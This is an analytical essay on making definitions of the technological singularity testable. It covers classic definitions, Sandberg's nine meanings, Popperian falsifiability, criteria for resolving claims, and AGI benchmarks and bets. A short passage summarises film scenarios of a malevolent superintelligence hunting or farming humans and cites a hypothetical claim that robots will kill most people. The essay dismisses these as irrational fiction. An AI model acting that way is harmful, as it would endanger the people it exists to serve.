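# How to define the technological singularity so that it can be tested

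## What people have meant by the technological singularity

The technological singularity is a supposed point in history after which technology, above all machine intelligence, makes human affairs unlike anything that came before. Mathematicians talked about such a point in the 1950s, and the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave it its current name in the 1980s. In 2026, several heads of AI companies announced that it had begun.

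Two people can agree on every relevant fact and still disagree about whether the singularity has come, because they use the word for different things. Suppose that AI systems do most of the work of designing their successors but still fail at some tasks most people find easy, and that the world economy grows by its usual few percent a year. Anyone who uses "singularity" to mean a process in which machines improve machines can fairly say that it has started, while anyone who means the arrival of minds superior to ours in every respect, or an explosion of economic growth, must say that it has not.

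### The founding statements

Histories of the idea usually start with an obituary, *John von Neumann*, in which the mathematician Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that all this seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could not go on living as they had. The wording is Ulam's, although later writers tend to attribute it to von Neumann; *What is the Singularity?*, a chapter from the futurist website Transpolitica, prints it as direct speech. Ulam's sentence describes the singularity as the result of acceleration so great that the existing way of life cannot survive it, and does not mention thinking machines.

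The British statistician I. J. Good brought thinking machines into the idea, though he did not use the word "singularity". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could then design even better ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. His definition is stricter than this argument requires, because a machine that surpassed people only at designing machines could start the same loop without being ultraintelligent in Good's sense.

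Vinge joined the two ideas. In a 1983 piece for the magazine *Omni*, which Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, quotes, he wrote that human history would reach "a kind of singularity" once we created intelligences greater than our own. The fuller statement came ten years later, in an essay for a symposium that NASA sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave as the cause of the coming change "the imminent creation by technology of entities with greater than human intelligence", and he saw four ways to get there:

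- single computers that become superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that do so together with their users;
- interfaces so intimate that the people using them count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

Superhuman minds would then speed up progress, partly by creating still more intelligent minds, and our models of the future would stop working. The essay describes a trigger (the superhuman mind) and two consequences (runaway progress and the failure of our models), but Vinge did not always distinguish them. He called superhumanity the essence of the singularity in one passage, and later said the essence was the "intellectual runaway".

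Vinge (2007) used stricter wording in a talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, saying that we may fairly soon "create (or become)" creatures who "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". The words "or become" make explicit what two of his four routes had implied, that the superhuman creatures might be us. The word "every" matters more, because in 1993 he had asked for greater-than-human intelligence without saying in how many respects. A system far better than people at mathematics but worse at running a household might meet the 1993 wording on a generous reading, but it plainly fails the 2007 wording.

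The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did most to popularize the term, describes the singularity in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), as quoted by Danaylov, as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". This definition describes a period rather than a point in time and doesn't specify a level of machine intelligence. Here Kurzweil is closer to Ulam than to Vinge. He also treats the merging of people and machines as part of the singularity, as reflected in the subtitles of the 2005 book, *When Humans Transcend Biology*, and its 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI*.

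The term also has much weaker uses. Transpolitica complains that Singularity University, which has run courses since 2008, applies it to almost any rapid disruption by a new technology, such as the replacement of film by digital photography. By that definition, there have already been dozens of singularities. Danaylov collected sixteen definitions by other people and left the seventeenth place open for the reader's own.

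### Where the "true singularity" comes from

Some accounts distinguish a "true singularity" from merely drastic change. The distinction goes back to Vinge, who held that radical change without superhuman intelligence would not qualify. He wrote in 1993 that without it we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

Vinge gave the reason in 1998, in replies to commentaries on his idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that nanotechnology, the building of things molecule by molecule, would not bring about a singularity without superintelligence. Vinge agreed. He thought our tools and design problems would become so complex that progress as a whole would level off, producing a golden age of great wealth and little further change.

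This makes Vinge's rule partly a choice of words and partly a forecast that human minds limit progress, so fast progress cannot last without better ones. If the forecast is right, the rule excludes almost no real cases, because decades of runaway progress will never happen with only human-level minds. If it is wrong, and large organisations with narrow but powerful tools keep technology accelerating for a century, Vinge could not call the result a singularity, even though it would fit Kurzweil's definition.

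The word has added to the trouble, since in mathematics a singularity is often a point where some quantity becomes infinite. Vinge never meant that, and in a conference talk, Vinge (2005) compared the technological singularity to a point where a mathematical function loses some regular property and to a point in physics where the rules profoundly change and what lies beyond is harder to know. He had conceded in the 1998 replies that the suggestion of infinity was probably the name's greatest weakness.

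### Nine meanings

The most careful inventory is *An overview of models of technological singularity*, by Anders Sandberg, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. It lists nine meanings from the literature and labels each with a letter.

| Sandberg's label | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
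| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces a mind smarter than any human |
| E. Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict from what we now know |
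| F. Phase transition | A new form of organisation takes over, for instance when posthumans or AIs succeed humanity |
| G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes |
| H. Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve and passes from speeding up to slowing down |
| I. Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some domain goes to infinity within a finite time |

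He noted that hardly anyone thinks the last of these is plausible. He also observed that many writers, including Vinge in 1993, combine several meanings, and that they often conflate things that are likely to occur in parallel but need not.

His own models show that one meaning can apply without another. In one, which he built from a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, superintelligence arrives without any acceleration. Human intelligence stays at a constant level *X*, while machine intelligence grows linearly, *Y*(*t*) = *a* + *bt*. The machines match humans at *t* = (*X* − *a*)/*b* and then pull ahead at the same steady rate *b*. People may well experience this as an explosion, because we are bad at telling apart levels of intelligence below our own. If our impression of a machine grows like *e*^(*a* + *bt*), the machine seems to stand still for a long time and then leap. This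 scenario fits meaning D and looks like meaning C, but it has no feedback loop, so judging by how sudden the change feels could mislead us.

Other pairs contradict each other. For the inflexion point (H), Sandberg used the logistic equation *X*′ = *r*(*K* − *X*)*X*, in which *X* is the stock of knowledge, *r* a growth rate and *K* the most that anyone could ever know. Growth peaks at *rK*²/4, when *X* reaches half of *K*, and then slows, so a quantity that obeys this equation cannot also show infinite progress (I). Accelerating change (A) is compatible with H only until that peak, and someone living before it would have trouble telling whether growth would later slow.

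Even if writers agreed on one meaning, they would still have questions to settle. Sandberg pointed out that a singularity might be local (one project takes off) or global (the whole economy does), and that it might run on the timescale of computers or of history. Writers also differ on whether to count the event, the process or the long trend as the singularity. That choice affects whether people could agree that it had happened. In a "hard takeoff", as Vinge described it in 2005, the transition might take less than 100 hours. In a "soft takeoff" it would take years, and people might disagree about when it began and ended.

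### Three schools

Sandberg saw three major groupings among the nine meanings, and they match the three schools of thought that Yudkowsky (2007) had described. Yudkowsky also distinguished between a core claim and a strong claim within each school.

Kurzweil is the best-known member of the accelerating change school. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The school's stronger claim is that this change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so we can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

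Yudkowsky associated the event horizon school with Vinge. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on them, the future will differ in kind from anything we know. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be as smart as a mind to predict what it would do, just as you would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move.

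The intelligence explosion school includes Good and Yudkowsky himself. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version of this view, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and intelligence rises rapidly to superintelligence before physical limits stop the process.

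All three core claims can be true together, and each makes the others more likely, but the strong claims tend to contradict each other. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like. This contradicts both the strong event horizon claim, that nobody can say anything about 2099, and the strong intelligence explosion claim, that progress would by then be far above the old curve. Those two claims also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky did not spell this out. If the world after superhuman minds is absolutely unpredictable, nobody is entitled to predict that it will contain a rapid ascent to superintelligence.

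Yudkowsky's sorting of people is less reliable than his sorting of claims. He took the event horizon to be the original meaning of "singularity" because Vinge, whom he placed in that school, coined the term. Danaylov places Vinge equally in the intelligence explosion school, and Vinge's 1993 essay supports this, since it gives runaway growth in intelligence as much prominence as the failure of our models. Yudkowsky also thought that a thesis needs premises and a conclusion, a requirement that most definitions fail to meet. Some people had defined the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, which is Sandberg's inflexion point, and he asked what made that moment interesting apart from its definition.

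### AGI, superintelligence and the explosion between them

Many people treat the singularity as another word for artificial general intelligence (AGI) or for superintelligence. AGI is an AI system that matches people across the whole range of intellectual tasks, though authors differ on how well it must perform and which people it must match. Superintelligence is well above that level. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used the word for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. He left open what it runs on and whether it is conscious. His "practically every" is a little more lenient than Good's "all" or Vinge's "every".

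Vinge also distinguished two senses of "smarter". He called a mind of human quality that runs much faster "weakly superhuman", and kept "strong superhumanity" for a difference in quality. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might never arrive at a human insight, however much thinking it did.

AGI and superintelligence are kinds of system. An intelligence explosion is a process that might lead from AGI to superintelligence, and the singularity is an event or period in history that some people expect to follow. None of these has to lead to the next. The philosopher Max More, one of the 1998 commentators, thought human-level AI fairly plausible and superintelligence much more remote, so he could have accepted AGI without expecting a singularity. In Sandberg's straight-line model, superintelligence arrives without an explosion. An explosion also need not start from AGI or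 take place wholly inside computers, since people with augmented brains or altered genes might set one off, according to a summary on the discussion site LessWrong.

These terms are easy to conflate. Transpolitica opens by equating the singularity with the anticipated creation of AGI. A few lines later, the same chapter defines it as an unprecedented break in human history set off by AIs "comprehensively more intelligent than humans". On this definition, the break takes at most perhaps a decade and its outcome is practically impossible to foresee. A machine that only matched human intelligence would meet the first definition but none of the conditions in the second.

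### Five candidate criteria

Five conditions recur in these definitions, and any one of them could be met without the others. The first is that machines surpass people at everything, as Good requires, and Vinge in his later writing. The second is that growth in technology or the economy becomes explosive, or follows a formula that reaches infinity at a definite date. The third is that AI systems speed up their own improvement, with each generation building a better one. The fourth is that even well-informed people can no longer predict what is coming. The fifth is that people merge with machines to the point where the machine part does some of their thinking.

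## What a claim needs before it can turn out false

A definition can be vague or unhelpful, but it can't be false, because it only states how a writer uses a word. A writer might define the singularity as the arrival of machines that surpass people at everything. Only a claim that uses the word can turn out false, such as the claim that the singularity will happen before 2045.

Definitions and factual claims are easy to mix up. Chemists found by measurement that lead melts at about 327 °C. If they had made that melting point part of the meaning of "lead", no experiment could have contradicted them, because a metal that melted at 400 °C would not have been lead. Something similar happens when people build the consequences of the singularity into its definition. In his 2007 talk, Vinge added to his definition that events beyond the singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm,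 and remarked that this makes long-term thinking impractical "almost by definition". If unforeseeability is part of what "singularity" means, the sentence "after the singularity, nobody will be able to foresee events" is true by definition and can't be tested. Defining the singularity by superhuman creatures alone leaves open whether unforeseeability follows, so we could discover that it doesn't.

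### "Some day" and "by 2045"

The philosopher Karl Popper held that scientific theories, unlike other theories, are falsifiable, which means that some possible observation would show them to be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that one black swan refutes "all swans are white", but nothing refutes "unicorns exist", since there could always be a unicorn somewhere we haven't looked. The forum thread *Karl Popper summoning demons* reproduces another of Popper's examples, the theory that some sequence of Latin verses makes the Devil appear if a person pronounces it in the right way at the right time and place. One success would verify this theory, but no number of failures would refute it, because there is always another sequence to try.

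The claim "the singularity will happen some day" can be confirmed but never refuted. However long we wait without seeing a singularity, one could still happen later. If we add "by the end of 2045", we can check on 1 January 2046 whether it happened in time. The date helps only if we have a way to tell whether the singularity has happened by a given year.

Someone who says the singularity will never happen could be proved wrong by a single singularity, but could never be proved right. The opposite is true of someone who says it will happen but gives no date. By Popper's standard, the denial is therefore the more scientific of the two claims, though that doesn't make it more likely to be true. Popper didn't think unfalsifiable claims were meaningless, and some become testable later, as Copernicus's Sun-centred system did.

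Vinge recognized in 1993 that his prediction needed dates. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years. The deadline in "within thirty years" moves later each time someone repeats the phrase, so Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

People can still rescue a claim after its deadline has passed, and Popper distinguished good rescues from bad ones. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet had to be, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Popper thought that Marxists, by contrast, explained the survival of capitalism by blaming counter-revolutionaries, without saying what else we should expect to observe if that were so. If the singularity doesn't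 arrive on time, a forecaster may likewise blame regulation or a shortage of chips, but this is a good rescue only if it comes with a new prediction that could also fail.

Adding a probability to a claim that something will happen "some day" doesn't make it testable. In *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) offered what they called the first objective metric of progress toward the singularity. They took nine abilities, such as learning and creativity, started from a probability of 50%, and used Bayes' theorem to update it on seven AI successes, such as Deep Blue's victory at chess. The final values averaged 83%, which they gave as the chance that AGI will come about. They warned that this implies no date. My main objection is that, without a date, no year of poor progress in AI could show the 83% to be wrong. The probabilities they fed in were subjective,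 and because the evidence consists only of successes, nothing in their table lowers a value. I also doubt the averaging. If AGI needs all nine abilities and they are independent, one should multiply the final values, which gives about 14%.

A testable claim can still be irrational. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the think tank Sapience Project, concluded that the "pulp" singularities of films such as *Terminator* and *The Matrix* are not scientific hypotheses. In *Terminator*, a malevolent superintelligence sends killer robots after people. In *The Matrix*, machines farm human bodies for electricity, though Eden notes that a body generates about as much as a potato. He objected that such plots are irrational because the machines acquire human malice without explanation, and that critics attack the films instead of the serious hypotheses.

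The claim "Robots will kill most of humanity before 2035" is far-fetched, but it meets Popper's criterion because it can be falsified. Eden thinks the serious hypotheses all combine acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. These hypotheses are more plausible but harder to test because, as he concedes, nobody has a satisfactory measure of machine intelligence.

### The clairvoyant's questions

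Decision analysts, who help people make choices under uncertainty, check whether their questions are clear with a thought experiment called the clairvoyance test. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every future fact, but not what the questioner had in mind, could answer it without asking what it meant.

Even a clairvoyant who knew every paper and prize of the coming decades couldn't say whether "AI will overtake human scientists by 2040" is true. She would need to know whether a single AI system has to do it and whether people may help. She would also need to know whether it has to overtake the average scientist or the best one, and in how many fields; whether discoveries are counted or weighted by importance, and who judges their importance; and whether "by 2040" includes 2040 itself. The claim needs six parts to settle these questions. The table shows one way to supply them, which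 narrows "scientists" to chemists.

| Part | What it settles | In a repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What we measure | The number of open chemistry problems, out of 50, on which an AI system without scientific advice from people does better than a team of five research chemists |
| Instrument | How we measure it | A contest in which both sides get six months and the same laboratory budget, and submit anonymous reports |
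| Threshold | What result counts | At least 40 of the 50 |
| Time window | When it has to happen | The contest ends before 1 January 2041, 00:00 UTC |
| Judge | Who reads the result | Nine chemists whom a national academy picks before the contest |
| Rule for disputed cases | What happens if the other parts don't settle it | A tie counts against the AI system; if nobody holds the contest, the claim is void |

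The clairvoyant can now answer yes, no or void without asking any questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a prompt similar to her test, which an AI agent uses to check draft forecasting questions for undefined terms, missing time zones and technicalities that could defeat their purpose.

Popper's account shows why a claim needs the last two parts. An observation refutes a theory only if people accept the observation, and they may suspect an error instead, as students do when they get the "wrong" result in a laboratory class and repeat the experiment. Any check they run can also be disputed, as can any check on that check. Somebody eventually has to decide, and it is better to agree on who will decide and how before anyone knows the result.

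A claim can pass the clairvoyance test and still be impossible to check, because the clairvoyant knows things that no real judge could find out. On Satisfice, the blog of the software tester James Bach, a reader passed on a definition by which the singularity comes when all the world's computers perform as many processing actions as all its human brains. If someone defined "processing action", the clairvoyant could name the day, but nobody else could, because no instrument counts what goes on in billions of brains. Bach objected that the parity wouldn't matter, and asked whether a billion trillion trillion old Atari consoles would be any richer in experience than one.

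Making a claim more precise can also make it less relevant. Someone who worries about machines overtaking scientists may fairly object that a chemistry contest doesn't test that worry. Forecasting researchers know this problem well, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* puts "Managing Rigor-Relevance Trade-offs" first in its list of ten challenges.

### Five standards for a criterion

Bach wrote that he couldn't take the singularity seriously until he saw "a workable test plan" for it. Such a plan has to start from a criterion worth testing, and a good criterion meets five standards:

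1. People can measure it.
2. It does not already hold of past events, such as the industrial revolution.
3. Ordinary fast progress does not meet it.
4. People can recognise it in time for the knowledge to matter.
5. It is hard to game.

Intelligence is hard to measure, which is a problem for any criterion that mentions it. IQ tests are built around human abilities, and Eden doubts that they help us measure machines. He also considers universal intelligence, a measure that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter designed for any agent. It scores an agent by how well it does across many environments, and rates the difficulty of problems by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Eden calls that quantity hard if not impossible to establish, so the definition is exact but doesn't give us a practical way to measure intelligence.

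Comparison with the past is meant to catch criteria that are too loose. Ulam's remark that human affairs could not go on as before also fits the industrial revolution, at least for hand-loom weavers. The reader who passed on the definition by processing actions also suggested that biotechnology might let people change themselves into something "unrecognizable", and Bach replied that education, weight loss and disguises already do that. In a talk in September 2005, Vinge compared the singularity with the printing press, agriculture and fire, and thought the rise of humankind among the animals was perhaps the closest analogy. According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts that superintelligence is coming but sees no reason to think it more important than earlier leaps in complexity. Chaisson may be right, but someone who agrees with him has little use for a word that means a break with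 everything before.

Ordinary fast progress is harder to exclude than it sounds, because exponential curves are easy to misread. On a graph, such a curve seems to run flat and then bend sharply upwards at an "elbow", and people often say that we have just reached it. Steve Sandvik, commenting on Bach's post, pointed out that the elbow depends on the scale of the graph, so people in the Dark Ages were at the elbow too. If a quantity grows as *e*^(*kt*), then *s* years later it is *e*^(*ks*) times as large, whatever the starting date. Rescaling the vertical axis by that factor gives the same graph, with the elbow in the same place relative to the new date. The claim that "the curve has turned upwards" therefore can't be true at one date and false at another.

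A definition should let people recognize the singularity in time because they want to act on that knowledge. Vinge suggested in his 1993 essay that the triggering event might surprise even the researchers involved, and in 2005 he compared the warning signs of a hard takeoff to those of an avalanche or an earthquake. A criterion that historians can apply only after fifty years of statistics may be sound, but it comes too late to be useful for this purpose. Criteria that give earlier warning tend to produce more false alarms, so this standard often conflicts with the requirement to exclude ordinary progress.

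Companies that sell AI have a reason to game any test that would let them announce the singularity. Bach compared building machines that fool people into thinking them smart to carving a Ferrari out of wax. Using test material that the developers have never seen gives some protection against gaming. Sceptics can also cheat, by moving the threshold once a machine has reached it. Eden observes that textbooks tend to define AI by whatever problems people consider difficult but solvable at the time of writing, and that feats once thought out of reach, such as grandmaster-level chess, later came to seem easy. Both sides can prevent this by putting the threshold in writing beforehand.

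### When there is no first moment

Some changes have no first moment, and Vinge's soft takeoff would be one of them. Nobody can name the day Britain became an industrial country, although it plainly became one between 1700 and 1850. Philosophers call this the puzzle of the heap. If you take sand from a heap one grain at a time, no single grain makes the difference between a heap and no heap.

The usual remedy is to set a cutoff. Many countries make people adults at 18, although people mature gradually. The cutoff is arbitrary, since 17 or 19 would have done nearly as well, but it is useful because everyone can tell who has reached it.

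The faster the quantity grows, the less the arbitrary choice of threshold matters. If the quantity doubles every *d* years, raising the threshold by a factor *f* delays the crossing by *d* × log₂ *f* years. Two people whose thresholds differ by a factor of four will therefore disagree about the date by two years if the quantity doubles every year, which hardly matters on the scale of history. If the quantity is the output of an economy that grows by 3% a year, and so doubles about every 23 years, they will disagree by about 47 years. For quantities that grow slowly, it is better to set two thresholds, one below which the answer is clearly no and one above which it is clearly yes, and to accept "undecided" in between.

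### Vinge's symptoms

Vinge thought life after the singularity was unimaginable, but he did tell people what to look for before it. At a USENIX conference, Vinge (2005) warned against trusting any trend extrapolation or any single grand projection. He advised working out several credible scenarios and watching for the symptoms of each. His 1993 essay and his talks of 2005 and 2007 contain enough symptoms to try this approach.

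| Sign | Source | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| *The singularity is approaching* | | |
| Automation replaces higher and higher-level jobs, until true technological unemployment arrives | 1993 | Yes, from employment statistics, once someone sets a threshold |
| Radical ideas become commonplace ever faster | 1993 | Partly, since the answer depends on which ideas one picks |
| Other creative workers share the science-fiction writers' trouble in staying ahead of technology | 1993 | Hardly; a survey could record the feeling but not its cause |
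| *The singularity is failing to come* | | |
| Hardware performance levels off in the early 2000s | 1993 | Yes, once someone says which measure of performance |
| Demand for hardware falls behind Moore's law | 2005, 2007 | Yes, from sales figures |
| Large software projects fail, more and more spectacularly | 2005, 2007 | Only as a failure rate for projects of a given size |
| The number of inventions that people could make but don't make grows exponentially | April 2005 | No |
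| Writing software remains a matter of software engineering | 2007 | Partly, if someone defines what would replace it |

Unemployment is the most useful of the signs that a singularity is approaching, because governments already count jobs. But a forecaster would have to separate job losses caused by machines from those caused by an ordinary recession, and define which jobs count as higher-level. Unemployment could also rise without a singularity in Vinge's sense, if many narrow tools replaced many professions but no superhuman mind existed.

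Vinge gave a figure for the spread of ideas. He recalled that when he began writing, new ideas took decades to reach the general public, but by 1993 the lead time seemed more like eighteen months. He conceded that he might be losing his imagination as he got older, and a slightly changed version of the essay, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, keeps the symptom but omits the figure. Checking the claim would require listing radical ideas before knowing how quickly they would spread, because otherwise it is too easy to remember the ones that caught on quickly.

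The hardware sign is the most precise because it has a quantity and a rough date, but it still leaves room for dispute. In the mid-2000s, processor clock speeds stopped rising as fast as they had for decades, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing. Someone who had bet that "hardware performance" would keep improving could have claimed to be right, and so could someone who had bet against it.

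Vinge also had a particular cause in mind, which was that people would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware. A curve that flattens because of physical limits is not evidence of that failure. His 2007 version is better in this respect because Moore's law breaks down with no physical barrier in sight, when software projects fail so badly that demand for faster chips dries up.

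The sign about missed inventions, which Vinge credited to Steve Edelson, can't be made testable, because nobody can count inventions that haven't been made. It also can't help us tell acceleration from stagnation, since Vinge listed it in April 2005 among the symptoms of technology levelling off, but in 2007 attributed it to progress accelerating too fast for human minds to keep up.

Along with these signs, Vinge proposed a half-joking Murphy's law to counter Moore's law. It says that the maximum effectiveness of software, *E*, grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, *H*. In the form *E* = *c* log *H*, every doubling of *H* adds the same fixed amount to *E*, so exponential growth in hardware would yield only linear gains in what programs can do. The equation has the form of a scientific law, and a plot of *E* against *H* could refute it, but no one has a general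 unit for the effectiveness of software.

The claim that the singularity will come some day could still be true even if every sign of failure appeared at once, because a curve that has stalled can start to rise again decades later. Those signs do count against Vinge's forecast, because he gave it an end date.

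## Machines that surpass humans at everything

Good's ultraintelligent machine has to outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, and Vinge's 2007 wording adds creative activities. A single task at which people still do better refutes the claim that such a machine exists, but no number of victories proves it, because someone can always think of another task. To make the claim provable too, testers have to write down a finite list of tasks before testing. They also have to choose which people the machine must beat and a rule for combining the results into one verdict.

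### Whom to beat, at what, and by which rule

Few adults can prove a theorem or draft a will, so a machine can surpass the median adult at both without being very good at either. It is harder to surpass an expert in each field, and harder still to surpass the best living person in each field. The hardest standard is humanity working together, with its laboratories, libraries and the results of earlier generations, because a machine could outperform every living chemist individually and still be outperformed by the chemical industry as a whole.

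The result also depends on whether the machine is compared with these people on overall record or task by task. An Olympic decathlon champion scores more points over ten events than any specialist could, yet would lose the 100 metres to the best sprinters and the javelin to the best throwers. A machine could likewise have a better overall record than any human and still lose to someone at every task. Elon Musk, who heads the AI company xAI, predicted that AI would probably be "smarter than any single human" in 2025. The forecast review *2025 in AI predictions* rated this mostly false, but added that AI's uneven ability makes the prediction difficult to grade.

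Most writers restrict "everything" to intellectual work, as Good and Vinge did, but the line between intellectual and physical work isn't sharp. Surgery and plumbing need both dexterity and judgement about a particular patient or pipe, so a machine that gives excellent advice but has no hands can't do either job. The restriction leaves out a large part of what people do for a living.

Suppose we divide a machine's output by an expert's in five domains, so that 1.0 means a tie. In this invented example, the machine scores 3.0 in mathematics, 2.0 in programming, 1.1 in legal drafting, 0.8 in teaching and 0.3 in household repairs.

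| Rule | All five domains | Without household repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratio | 1.44 | 1.73 |
| Share of domains in which the machine is ahead | 60% | 75% |
| Worst domain | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The machine has comfortably surpassed the experts if we go by its average, but it is nowhere near doing so if we go by its worst domain. More measurement can't settle which standard to use, because people on both sides accept the same five numbers.

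The average of the ratios depends on which number goes on top. If we divide the expert's output by the machine's, the ratios become 0.33, 0.5, 0.91, 1.25 and 3.33, and their average is 1.27. The same rule therefore ranks the machine and the expert each above the other. The geometric mean, here the fifth root of the product, avoids this because it gives 1.10 one way and 0.91 the other. One large ratio can also hide poor results elsewhere. If the machine became 30 times as good as the expert at mathematics, the average would rise to 6.84, even with household repairs still at 0.3.

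The share of domains can also be manipulated by dividing them differently. Splitting mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics, with the machine ahead in all three, raises the share from 60% to 71% without any change in the machine. Only the worst-domain rule fits the word "everything", but it lets failure at the least important task disqualify a machine. Under that rule, a machine that could cure most diseases but couldn't fold laundry would not have surpassed humans.

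### Attempts to write the test down

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind made an early attempt in *Levels of AGI*. They rated systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes as depth and breadth. They used several human standards instead of one and named a level for each. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. They judged the chatbots of 2023 competent at only a narrow set of tasks. But they left the list of tasks open, so two people could assign the same system different levels.

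*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the tests that psychologists use on people. They take ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an account of human abilities that psychologists built over a century by studying which test results rise and fall together. They leave out physical skills and give each ability 10 points out of 100. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

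| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The zeros for memory storage come from tasks that most people find trivial, such as remembering what yesterday's conversation was about. Both models also scored zero on avoiding made-up facts.

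Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected that the average lets excellent mathematics make up for a missing memory. He replaced it with the generalized mean,

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*),

where the *s* are the scores for the *n* abilities and *p* sets how far strengths may offset weaknesses. At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, near *p* = 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. In Fourati's figures, GPT-5 gets 58 at *p* = 1 (a point more than in the table above), 16 at *p* = 0 and 0 at *p* = −1. His own measure averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24 and GPT-4 a score of 7.

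The true geometric mean of GPT-5's scores is 0, because one of them is zero, which makes their product zero. Fourati gets 16 by replacing that zero with a tiny positive number, and the result depends on the number he chooses. A number a hundred times smaller would give about 10.

The dispute is more about how to report progress than about whether a system counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term AGI for a score of 100%. Each of the ten abilities is worth at most 10 points, so a system reaches 100% only with full marks in all ten, and the average, the geometric mean and the minimum are then equal.

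The cap on each ability makes the test much less useful for detecting a singularity. GPT-5 already has the full 10 points in mathematics, so a system that solved the hardest open problem in mathematics would get the same score. The test can show that a machine has caught up with an educated adult, but not that it far surpasses the best humans. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, also concludes that the 2025 systems fail this definition, but notes that Hendrycks and colleagues don't state whether it is enough for a machine to perform well when someone prompts it.

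Another list comes from a bet between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known sceptic about generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. On 30 December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they bet on whether AI would be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They drew the tasks from three levels of human ability.

| Whom the AI has to match | Tasks |
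|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and summarise it without spoilers; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

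Six of the ten tasks lie below the top level, so an AI that does eight has to do at least two at the top. It can still fail the other two completely. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks so that the bet wouldn't depend on advances in hardware. They ruled out using ten separate systems, and suggested a limit of about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. The bet needs its panel of judges to decide the outcome, since "Oscar-calibre" is a matter of taste.

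Brundage risks $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. Purely as a wager, that makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of success above 10 in 11, or about 91%. Marcus predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. In mid-2026, his *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* put the number that AI could do at "no more than two". He didn't name them, and he has a stake in a low count, so his figure is not an independent ruling.

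### Test scores in late 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles that tests whether an AI can teach itself new skills. People can solve all the puzzles. The top AI score was below 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026 and had risen to 30.2% by 24 July, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*.

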